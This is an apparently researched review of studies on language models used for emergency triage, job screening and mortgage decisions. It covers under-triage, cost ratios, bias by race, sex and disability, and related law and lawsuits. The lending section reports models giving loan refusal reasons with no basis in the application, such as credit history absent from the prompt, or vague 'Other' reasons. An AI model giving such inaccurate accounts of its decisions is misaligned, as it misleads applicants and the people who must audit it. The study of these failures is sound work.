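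Some of that difference comes from the scoring. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers, assigning each a letter based on its main recommendation. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no test results, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or a check was impossible. The judges often scored this as C, which means being seen within 24 to 48 hours, even though the advice was to be seen that day. All the free-text misses on the emergency vignettes were Cs.

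Doctors may disagree about whether such an answer counts as a miss. A physician on the team reviewed two of the free-text answers to the emergency vignettes and thought that both were safe and that C was the appropriate level. But clinicians in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) judged a similar answer more strictly. A patient with heart disease described chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety, and advised emergency care if the patient developed warning signs such as new or severe chest pain. The clinicians considered this a mistake because the urgent advice was conditional and came second.

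Conditional advice leaves part of the triage to the patient. Ellen Marsh, the 58-year-old with pressure across her chest, would have to decide whether it counted as severe chest pain. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites a 2006 estimate that 36% of adults have basic or lower health literacy. Many of them could find that decision difficult.

The rerun is also small, with only four emergency vignettes and at most 48 answers to them in each format. The team could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. In Ramaswamy's test, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency on those four prompts, a much lower rate than 52%, but one of the three it got right was the symptom-only asthma prompt, and it had got the other 15 versions of that prompt wrong.

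The format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's results, because the six other models did better with the same prompt. They sent the asthma patient with test findings to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The difference could come from the underlying model or from OpenAI's instructions to it.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They trained a simple classifier to identify emergencies from a model's internal activity as it processed each vignette. The classifier separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whichever answer format the prompt requested, but the signal for an emergency was weaker just before the model chose an answer letter. These models are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, but the result suggests that a model can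 represent a case's urgency internally without its answer fully reflecting it.

The ban on follow-up questions also matters. In the rerun, 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that models have the knowledge to ask for missing facts, but their training gives them no objective to do so. A fair test would let the model ask its questions and give it answers written in advance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

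### How likely must an emergency be to justify a referral?

Even a model that estimates risk perfectly needs a rule for turning the estimate into advice. The threshold rule described earlier comes from comparing the expected harm of not referring the patient, *p* × *R*, with the expected harm of referring, 1 − *p*. Here *p* is the probability of an emergency, and *R* is how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer a patient unnecessarily.

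Referral is the better choice when

*p* × *R* > 1 − *p*

Adding *p* to both sides gives *p* × (1 + *R*) > 1, and therefore

*p* > 1/(1 + *R*)

For a patient with a 20% chance of an emergency, the rule gives these results:

| Cost ratio *R* | Refer if *p* is above | Expected cost of not referring | Expected cost of referring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.1 | 0.8 | Don't refer |
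| 1 | 50.0% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Don't refer |
| 5 | 16.7% | 1.0 | 0.8 | Refer |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 | Refer |

The advice for this patient changes at a ratio of 4, where both choices have an expected loss of 0.8. A model with a good estimate of 20% could therefore still miss an emergency because it acts as if the ratio were 1.

The rule simplifies real triage by treating every missed emergency as equally bad, although an hour's delay does more harm with a stroke than with many other conditions. It also allows only two choices, and adding a third, such as a same-day appointment, would require another threshold.

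Human triage standards tolerate more over-triage than under-triage. According to *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, acceptable under-triage is below 10%, while over-triage can be as high as 50%. These limits don't show exactly how much worse one error is than the other, because the number of errors of each kind also depends on how many patients have emergencies. People can miss the standard by a wide margin too, as in the same study, where senior medical students and junior doctors under-triaged about 80% of the vignettes that experts had rated as emergencies.

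### What cost ratio do the models use?

Yamin and colleagues inferred cost ratios from models' decisions. Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot also answers health questions, led the research with Carnegie Mellon University. The team used Ramaswamy's vignettes to test six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort (18 configurations).

For each case, the researchers compared the model's probability of an emergency with its separate yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately. One patient was a 58-year-old man who had passed red urine once that morning without pain and now felt fine. If a model answers yes for most patients it puts above 20% and no for most of those below, its decisions imply a cost ratio of 4, meaning that missing an emergency is four times as bad as sending someone to the emergency department unnecessarily.

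The probabilities ranked patients well, with a ranking accuracy between 0.95 and 0.99. This means that when one emergency and one non-emergency were chosen at random, the model gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. An earlier test used 10,000 pairs of real hospital visits, and HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reported that the model in that test picked the more urgent patient about as well as a physician.

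But the 64 emergencies in Yamin's main analysis are the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases as before, so the figure of 0.95 to 0.99 also depends on two conditions. A second analysis added the textbook emergencies and the borderline cases, bringing the number of emergency scenarios to 20. In that analysis, the models at high reasoning effort had a ranking accuracy of 0.88 to 0.94. This range is still good, and it is a better guide to how the models would do with a wider range of patients.

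The models' rankings were similar, but their decisions were very different. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies in the main analysis and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. When no priorities were stated, the other models that Yamin and colleagues compared caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and had false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. This suggests that the models differ more in how readily they refer patients than in how well they recognise emergencies.

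The team then stated in the prompt how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary referral. When the prompt said it was five or ten times as bad, GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies. In the wider set of cases, the gain was about 30%. A hospital could make this change by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

The models did not all follow the stated ratio equally well. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from 0.01 to 100.

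- GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed them closely when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, they hardly changed their decisions.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction, but by less than the prompt asked, especially at extreme ratios.

A hospital would therefore need to check that its model applies the ratio. It could also ask the model only for the probability and apply the threshold with ordinary software.

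Yamin and colleagues couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health for their comparison, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions. They also note that the cost ratio explains only part of the gap, since at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed.

The effect of the stated ratio also suggests that the threshold wasn't the only problem. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. In the main analysis, GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies with the ratio stated, without extra false alarms, so its default decisions can't have made full use of its own estimates. Stating the ratio seems to have made the decisions more consistent as well as more cautious.

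The default cost ratios of all 18 configurations, including those of GPT-5-mini, favoured safety moderately to strongly, whereas ChatGPT Health behaved as if unnecessary referrals were the greater concern. One possible reason is poor calibration, which Yamin and colleagues found in most of the models. Suppose a model refers every patient whose risk of an emergency it estimates at above 20%, but 60% of the patients it puts at 20% really have one. Its cost ratio is 4 by its own estimates but only about 0.67 when measured against the real risk, so it will miss many emergencies while appearing cautious.

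The researchers therefore suggest that a hospital choose its threshold by testing the model on a sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed. If the model ranks patients correctly, a suitable threshold can compensate for probabilities that are consistently too low or too high.

### Do models use what the patient says next?

No threshold will help if a model's estimates become less accurate as the patient provides more information. Srirag and colleagues found that the probability of the correct level fell as their triage conversations went on. They deleted or moved some turns to find out which parts of a conversation determined the model's answer.

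The first four turns, in which patients say why they have come, mattered most. Deleting them changed a model's agreement with the correct levels by between 0.02 and 0.21, and later turns didn't make up for the loss. Deleting large parts of the later conversation made almost no difference. The researchers call this anchoring on the chief complaint, after people's tendency to stick too closely to the first information they get. But when the researchers moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the models' final scores returned to normal. The models therefore seem to anchor on the content of the complaint more than on its position.

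This kind of anchoring could hurt Ellen Marsh if she began by saying she felt sick and tired and mentioned the pressure in her chest only when the nurse asked, but probably not if she mentioned the pressure first.

A model can identify the warning signs of an emergency and still under-triage the patient. Srirag and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the later turns of the simulated conversations. Both models listed an average of 3.8 signs for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients. Yet the models' triage levels clustered at 2 and 3, and every model under-triaged level 1 patients at every stage. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health similarly mentioned the carbon dioxide reading in its explanations but still recommended waiting. The parallel is only suggestive, because Ramaswamy's vignettes gave all the information in one message.

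When the models could choose when to answer, most answered a quarter or half of the way through the rest of the conversation, while clinicians tended to wait longer. Extra reasoning didn't solve the problem for most models. A majority vote didn't either, because the models agreed with each other more than with the correct answer and so tended to make the same mistakes.

The test probably exaggerates the overall harm from this preference for the middle levels. The researchers used roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, so about a fifth of the simulated patients were level 1, compared with about 6% of the Boston visits described earlier. But the error matters most for level 1 patients, who need lifesaving treatment at once.

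### Changes in wording and a preference for inaction

Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's decision. In Ramaswamy's test, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis-line message in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the risk of suicide.

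Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

A general preference for inaction is unlikely to be the main reason models miss emergencies. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models facing moral dilemmas favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the phrasing of the question. In triage, both tendencies could lead a model to keep a patient at home when it is asked a yes-or-no question about going to hospital. But when Yamin and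 colleagues compared models using exactly this kind of question, most caught nearly all the emergencies.

### Results on real patient records

Prompt wording made a large difference in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, June 2026). The study used the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department over about five months, and compared the Emergency Severity Index levels assigned by the models with those assigned by nurses. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and reached the top of that range only when the prompt took the model through the triage steps in order. The researchers concluded that this kind of prompt seemed to matter more than the model's design or size.

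Srirag and colleagues found little benefit from step-by-step prompting, but their basic prompt already contained the full triage rules, which may explain the difference. The German results are also limited because they measure agreement with nurses rather than accuracy, and nurses make triage errors too.

Benning and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied substantially between repeat runs in 23% of cases. The models were overconfident, with an average gap of 10 to 36 percentage points between stated confidence and actual performance, depending on the model. A nurse could not safely use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

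Models can miss patients who need admission and also recommend it for patients who don't. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models up to 39,375 cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and asked, among other things, whether each patient needed admission. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of the patients whom physicians admitted, but also wrongly recommended admission for about 43% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% and wrongly recommended admission for 24% of the others.

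A lower threshold for admission could explain Qwen's slightly higher detection rate, but probably not the whole difference in false alarms. GPT-5 in Instant mode identified fewer than 25% of admissions and wrongly recommended admission for about 15% of the other patients. That is only slightly better than guessing, so changing the weight given to missed admissions relative to false alarms would help little.

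Other tests have found far fewer missed emergencies than Ramaswamy's. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review that includes some tools older than ChatGPT, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17%. None of the studies it covers reported serious harm from the AI's triage, but some were too small to detect rare harm. One of these had only 126 assessments, 14 of which were under-triaged.

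## Whom do models favour when they screen job and loan applicants?

When a résumé states the candidate's sex, race and disability, recent chat models slightly favour women and Black candidates and slightly disadvantage disabled ones. Several earlier tests found that models preferred white people, but most of those tests indicated race only indirectly, through a name or a dialect. In a mortgage test from November 2026, three of four small models refused more applications when the home was in a neighbourhood with a large minority population. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the outcome depends on the kind of model, the task and how the application indicates the applicant's identity.

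Hiring has no standard like the Emergency Severity Index for judging which applicant was the right choice. Researchers therefore mostly measure whether an applicant's identity changes a decision, and can rarely show that a particular decision was wrong.

### Résumés that state the candidate's identity

The broadest evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which tested 29 models on 177 occupations covering nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates with education, experience, grades and skills drawn from public labour data, and GPT-4o wrote neutral descriptions of their past jobs. They then made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not, with all three stated in a short block near the top.

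Each model read the job requirements and two résumés from different candidates, then answered "1" or "2". Every model made 70,800 such choices. Because the two candidates differed in qualifications as well as identity, the researchers used a regression to separate the influence of each characteristic:

log(*P*₁/*P*₂) = sum of *w* × (*x*₁ − *x*₂) over all characteristics

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the chances of choosing each candidate, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their values on a characteristic, and *w* is the weight the model gives it. If the candidates differ only in sex, the right-hand side is the weight for being a woman. In the 20 post-trained models, that weight was 0.119. Since *e*^0.119 is about 1.13, these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

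The effect on a single decision is small. The models would choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100. Wang and colleagues equate the female advantage with roughly one extra year of education, but the models gave education little weight. A year of work experience counted for more than four times as much, so the advantage is worth less than three months of experience.

However, the bias was mostly consistent across models. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, while the effect of disability varied. Someone who loses out to one prejudiced employer can apply to another, but that helps less if the second uses a model with the same bias.

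Disabled candidates did worst when they had no work experience. Their résumés also lacked evidence of general skills, because these appeared only in the descriptions of past jobs. By the regression's weights, the disability penalty was about 11% for these candidates, compared with 7% for those who had worked. Women without experience still had an advantage, but it fell from about 15% to 10%. Wang and colleagues see a parallel with human evaluators, who tend to expect less of marginalised groups when information is missing.

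### Are human employers fairer?

For comparison, the researchers used a review of 169 correspondence experiments, in which employers receive fictitious applications and researchers count the positive replies.

| Comparison | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

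The models' figure for race is 9% here and 8% above because this table averages separate estimates for each model.

Estimates of human employers' bias vary between experiments. Wang and colleagues also cite a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies, in which Black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive responses. In a US experiment on disability, the gap was 26%. Whichever benchmark is used, human employers were less favourable to these applicants than the models were.

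Even with a better benchmark, the comparison would have a weakness, because employers in experiments on race usually have to infer race from a name, whereas these models read it in a labelled block. A model might treat a labelled identity with special care and still disfavour an applicant because of a name.

### What does post-training change?

Ten of the post-trained models have a publicly available earlier version that has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions and found that post-training increased the advantage for female applicants by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

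Those percentages are large partly because the starting effects were close to zero. The earlier versions barely responded to anything in the résumés, and post-training also raised the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Dividing each identity weight by the weight on work experience shows how much identity mattered relative to a factor an employer would want the model to use.

| Group | Chance against an otherwise identical rival, before | After | Effect in months of work experience, before | After |
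|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 53.2% | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black candidates | 50.5% | 52.4% | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled candidates | 49.1% | 47.8% | −4.4 | −2.6 |

After post-training, disabled candidates lost more often, but their disability mattered less relative to their experience. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from models learning to respond to the résumé at all. The matched pairs also can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because post-training combines instruction-following, safety training and much else.

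To investigate why only disabled candidates lose out, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo 3, the one model family in their sample with fully open training data. They looked at 110,295 safety-related examples, about 5% of one post-training dataset. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples containing arguments for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

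They also examined the internal activity of the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They switched one label on the first candidate, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this pushed the activity towards the answer "1". At the final layer, post-training raised that push by 0.440 for Black candidates and 0.267 for women but lowered it by 0.083 for disabled candidates.

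Both findings fit the idea that safety training taught the models to treat race and gender favourably but neglected disability. Neither proves it, because the researchers didn't retrain a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty went away.

### Why did earlier tests favour white candidates?

The best-known contrary result comes from a test of résumé retrieval by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024). White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of their comparisons, and Black men fared worst, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The 85% figure doesn't show how far ahead the white-associated names were, so it can't be compared with the 8% advantage for Black candidates in Wang's test.

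Wilson and Caliskan also tested a different kind of software, embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers. A program then ranks résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job advert. An embedding model doesn't compare two applicants and write an answer, so the norms a chat model learns in post-training have little chance to affect the ranking.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, signalling the writer's race through dialect without mentioning it. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Yet when asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved the direct answers without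 removing the prejudice against the dialect.

Post-trained chat models can also disadvantage Black men when only a name indicates the applicant's race. An and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on more than 360,000 randomised résumés. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's summary, the models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. In Wang and colleagues' test, by contrast, a Black man had about the same advantage over a white man as a Black woman had over a white woman.

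| Test | Type of model | Task | Signal of identity | Result for Black candidates or speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding | Rank résumés against a job | Name | Mostly worse |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Text prediction and chat | Match a speaker to a job | Dialect | Worse |
| An and colleagues | Chat | Score a résumé | Name | Worse for men, better for women |
| Wang and colleagues | Chat | Choose between two résumés | Stated outright | Slightly better |

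The pattern suggests that models are more careful about race when someone states it. The way a trait is signalled can also matter in triage, where Gemini's decisions tilted against women only when the patient's name changed as well as the stated sex. But the tests used different generations of models, and Wang's are the newest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so improvements in the models could explain part of the change. For an employer, the tests with names are probably the better guide to the risk of bias, because real résumés have names on them but rarely state the applicant's race.

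### The wording of the job advert

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job advert as well as the candidate. They asked six small open models to act as a recruiter and rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. The candidates' profiles listed identical qualifications and stated their sex or race.

The researchers wrote 40 adverts for the gender test, half with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". For the race test, they wrote 20 pairs of adverts, and both adverts in a pair had the same job title. In one, the employer welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and in the other, the employer asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style".

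The competitive wording lowered women's ratings, and the supportive wording partly reversed this. The "cultural fit" wording lowered the ratings of non-white candidates by much more. The effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-white candidates, on a scale from 0 (the two sets of ratings are evenly matched) to 1 (every rating in one set is higher than every rating in the other). When the models played job seekers, the same wording made non-white characters less interested in applying.

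The result for women is harder to interpret because the job titles changed along with the wording. A competitive advert might be for a regional director and a supportive one for a patient care coordinator. A low rating could therefore reflect a stereotype about the job rather than a reaction to the adjectives, a problem the race test avoids.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also stated identity outright, but women were disadvantaged in their test and favoured in Wang and colleagues' test. Model size probably doesn't fully explain this, since both studies tested a small Llama 3.2 model. The task may matter more. Wang and colleagues asked which of two people to hire, while Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked whether a job suits a person, which leaves more room for stereotypes about who does what. In a further experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the explicit label for sex or race was the main cause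 of the differences, with the wording acting as a trigger.

### Mortgage applications

Human lending decisions already show a large racial gap. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). A gap remains after accounting for credit score, income and debt.

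Bowen and colleagues ran the first prominent test of a language model as a lender in 2024. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 applications built from 1,000 real mortgage records, varying the stated race and the credit score. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. GPT-4 Turbo was a post-trained chat model, so stating an applicant's race to such a model does not guarantee the favourable treatment that Wang and colleagues saw in hiring.

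Agarwal and colleagues took real loan applications that lenders had refused in five states and presented each one twice, without stating the applicant's race. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other used figures from a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own income, loan and debts stayed the same. The researchers ran the resulting 8,373 pairs on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and analysed 15 groups, one for each combination of state and type of neighbourhood.

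| Model | Average extra refusals for the minority neighbourhood | Groups with a significant gap in refusals | Groups in which the minority version got significantly more reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

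The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications had a white neighbourhood. The second model in the table is a version of Llama adapted for finance, so specialist training did not remove the problem.

The last column covers pairs in which the model refused both versions. Mistral would pass an audit of approvals alone, but it gave an average of 3.47 reasons per refusal for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 2.56 for the white version. It also cited the catch-all reason "Other" in 51.3% of refusals for the Hispanic version, compared with 7.7% for the white version.

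Some of the reasons the models gave for refusing loans had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of refusals for the matching white ones, although the prompt contained no credit information. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods even though the ratio of the loan to the home's value was the same.

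The gaps may well be smaller in practice. The models had no credit score or savings to use, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The prompt also gave the minority share of the population as a percentage. A lender could leave that out, though an address might convey similar information. The models were small, and the researchers did not use the prompt format each model was trained on. Larger commercial models could behave differently.

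Bias can also affect a loan application before anyone decides on it. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage paperwork, added a deposit from a named person to a bank statement and asked which deposits might have come from abroad. The models flagged non-English names more often than English ones, by an average of 58.3 percentage points. A purpose-built agent reduced the gap to 33.1 points. A flag could lead to extra questions and delay for an applicant whose deposit came from a relative in the same country.

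### What must lenders explain?

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific and principal reasons for refusing credit. Agarwal and colleagues point out that citing the lender's internal standards is not enough, and that an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking the rule. "Other" gives applicants nothing to correct or dispute. A false claim about their credit history may be worse, because it leads them to try to fix the wrong thing.

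Telling the models to be fair made this problem worse. With the original prompt, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model and group. With a prompt to avoid discrimination and comply with the Act, they did so in 35. Qwen gave minority applicants fewer specific reasons and more vague ones.

The duty still applies in late 2026, but it was designed for notices that lenders write themselves. Agarwal and colleagues list open questions, such as whether a lender must be able to trace a model's reason to a fact in the application and who is accountable when the model belongs to another company.

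A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-203/22 that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a mathematical formula or a full list of computing steps would not be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

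The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. This is essentially a counterfactual test on one person's application, and a lender can run it on a language model without knowing how the model works inside. The ruling binds courts throughout the EU. A lender that only passed on a model's written reasoning would be taking a risk, because that text may leave out what drove the decision.

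### What must employers show?

US law puts more weight on hiring outcomes than on explanations. Private employers generally don't have to tell applicants why they were rejected. But under the four-fifths rule, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority group's rate. A lower figure counts as initial evidence of discrimination, and the employer must then show that the selection method is relevant to the job.

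All three differences in Wang's test would pass. Men's rate was about 89% of women's, white candidates' about 92% of Black candidates', and disabled candidates' about 94% of non-disabled candidates'. The human employers in the correspondence experiments would fail on race, where the ratio was 68%. Ratios in a real shortlist could differ, because they depend on the applicants and on how many the employer selects.

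New York City goes further with Local Law 144, which the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the country. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The required figures cover sex and race or ethnicity but not disability, so an audit could miss bias against the only group that Wang and colleagues found at a disadvantage.

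The state comptroller judged enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit.

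That may be changing. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff.

### Who is responsible, the employer or the software company?

The main US lawsuit on this question is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that employers using Workday's AI tools turned down every one of his applications, more than 100 in all, sometimes within hours (BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue on the theory that its tools disproportionately harm protected groups.

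The court has also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, because they may have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a California company could therefore face such claims from applicants in other states.

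More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that nothing shows its AI scored most of these people. It also says applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison would be useful if it covered rejection rates for each group of employers, but it relies on the applicants' own accounts.

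Workday also argues that recruiters make the decisions, but human review may be a weaker safeguard than this implies. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened résumés with a racially biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the applicants will have to argue their case without the company's own bias tests. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test results, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit of a hiring tool, but the company that makes the tool can keep its own tests secret. The hearing on the class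 action is due on 9 March 2027.

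## Can the bias be removed?

Researchers can reduce bias in a language model's decisions, but none of the remedies they have tested works for every model and task. Deleting a patient's name, age and sex from the notes stops the model from using them, but also removes facts a nurse would need. Telling a model to be fair helps some models and makes others worse. Editing a model's internal calculations almost eliminated bias in a hiring test but reduced it much less on medical notes.

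### Hiding the patient's identity

In one variant of their Boston test, Young and Matthews deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex and changed the remaining pronouns to "they". This made both versions of each note identical, so any remaining flips were noise. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it read identical notes twice, and GPT-4.1-Nano's fell from 9.9% to 4.8%. The other three models flipped about as often as before or more often.

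Deleting these details also reduced the models' agreement with the hospital's nurses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58, DeepSeek fell further, from 0.54 to 0.45, and Nemotron fell sharply, from 0.44 to 0.21. Some of the drop may come from losing the patient's age, which often matters medically.

Young and Matthews therefore also tried removing only the name and sex. DeepSeek's ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.25 when the notes kept the age and to 1.00 when they didn't, and the researchers conclude that age accounts for the remaining bias. Their comparison can't show this. The female and male versions of a note are identical once the name and sex are removed, so they compared each shortened note with its full original. The 1.25 therefore reflects how DeepSeek's ratings changed when the name and sex were removed,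 not a difference between women and men of the same age.

Young and Matthews tried to separate the effects of name and sex, more convincingly for DeepSeek than for Gemini. DeepSeek's changed decisions disadvantaged women more often than men when only the sex changed, but split evenly when only the name changed, so the stated sex seems to matter more. For Gemini, changing only the name altered 18.5% of decisions and changing only the sex altered 19.2%, but changing both altered just 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the stated sex makes Gemini's answers more stable. A simpler explanation is that they ran the single-change tests on a different online service from the main test, and the two services may not give identical answers.

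### Indirect clues

Real notes contain other clues to a patient's background, such as insurance or the need for an interpreter. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 of these clues on GPT-4o-mini, using 220 emergency records. Each clue had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as "speaks English fluently" and "speaks limited English". For about three-quarters of the clues, the two versions led to significantly different average urgency levels. For some clues, both versions shifted the level in the same direction.

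Zhang also found that white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients whom nurses had rated equally urgent. GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency, so it could favour white patients even if the notes never mentioned race.

Not all of these shifts are bias, because some clues contain medical information, such as a recent hospital stay or how quickly the patient arrived after symptoms began. The ambulance sentence mentioned a delay in finding transport, so the test can't isolate the effect of the ambulance. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model.

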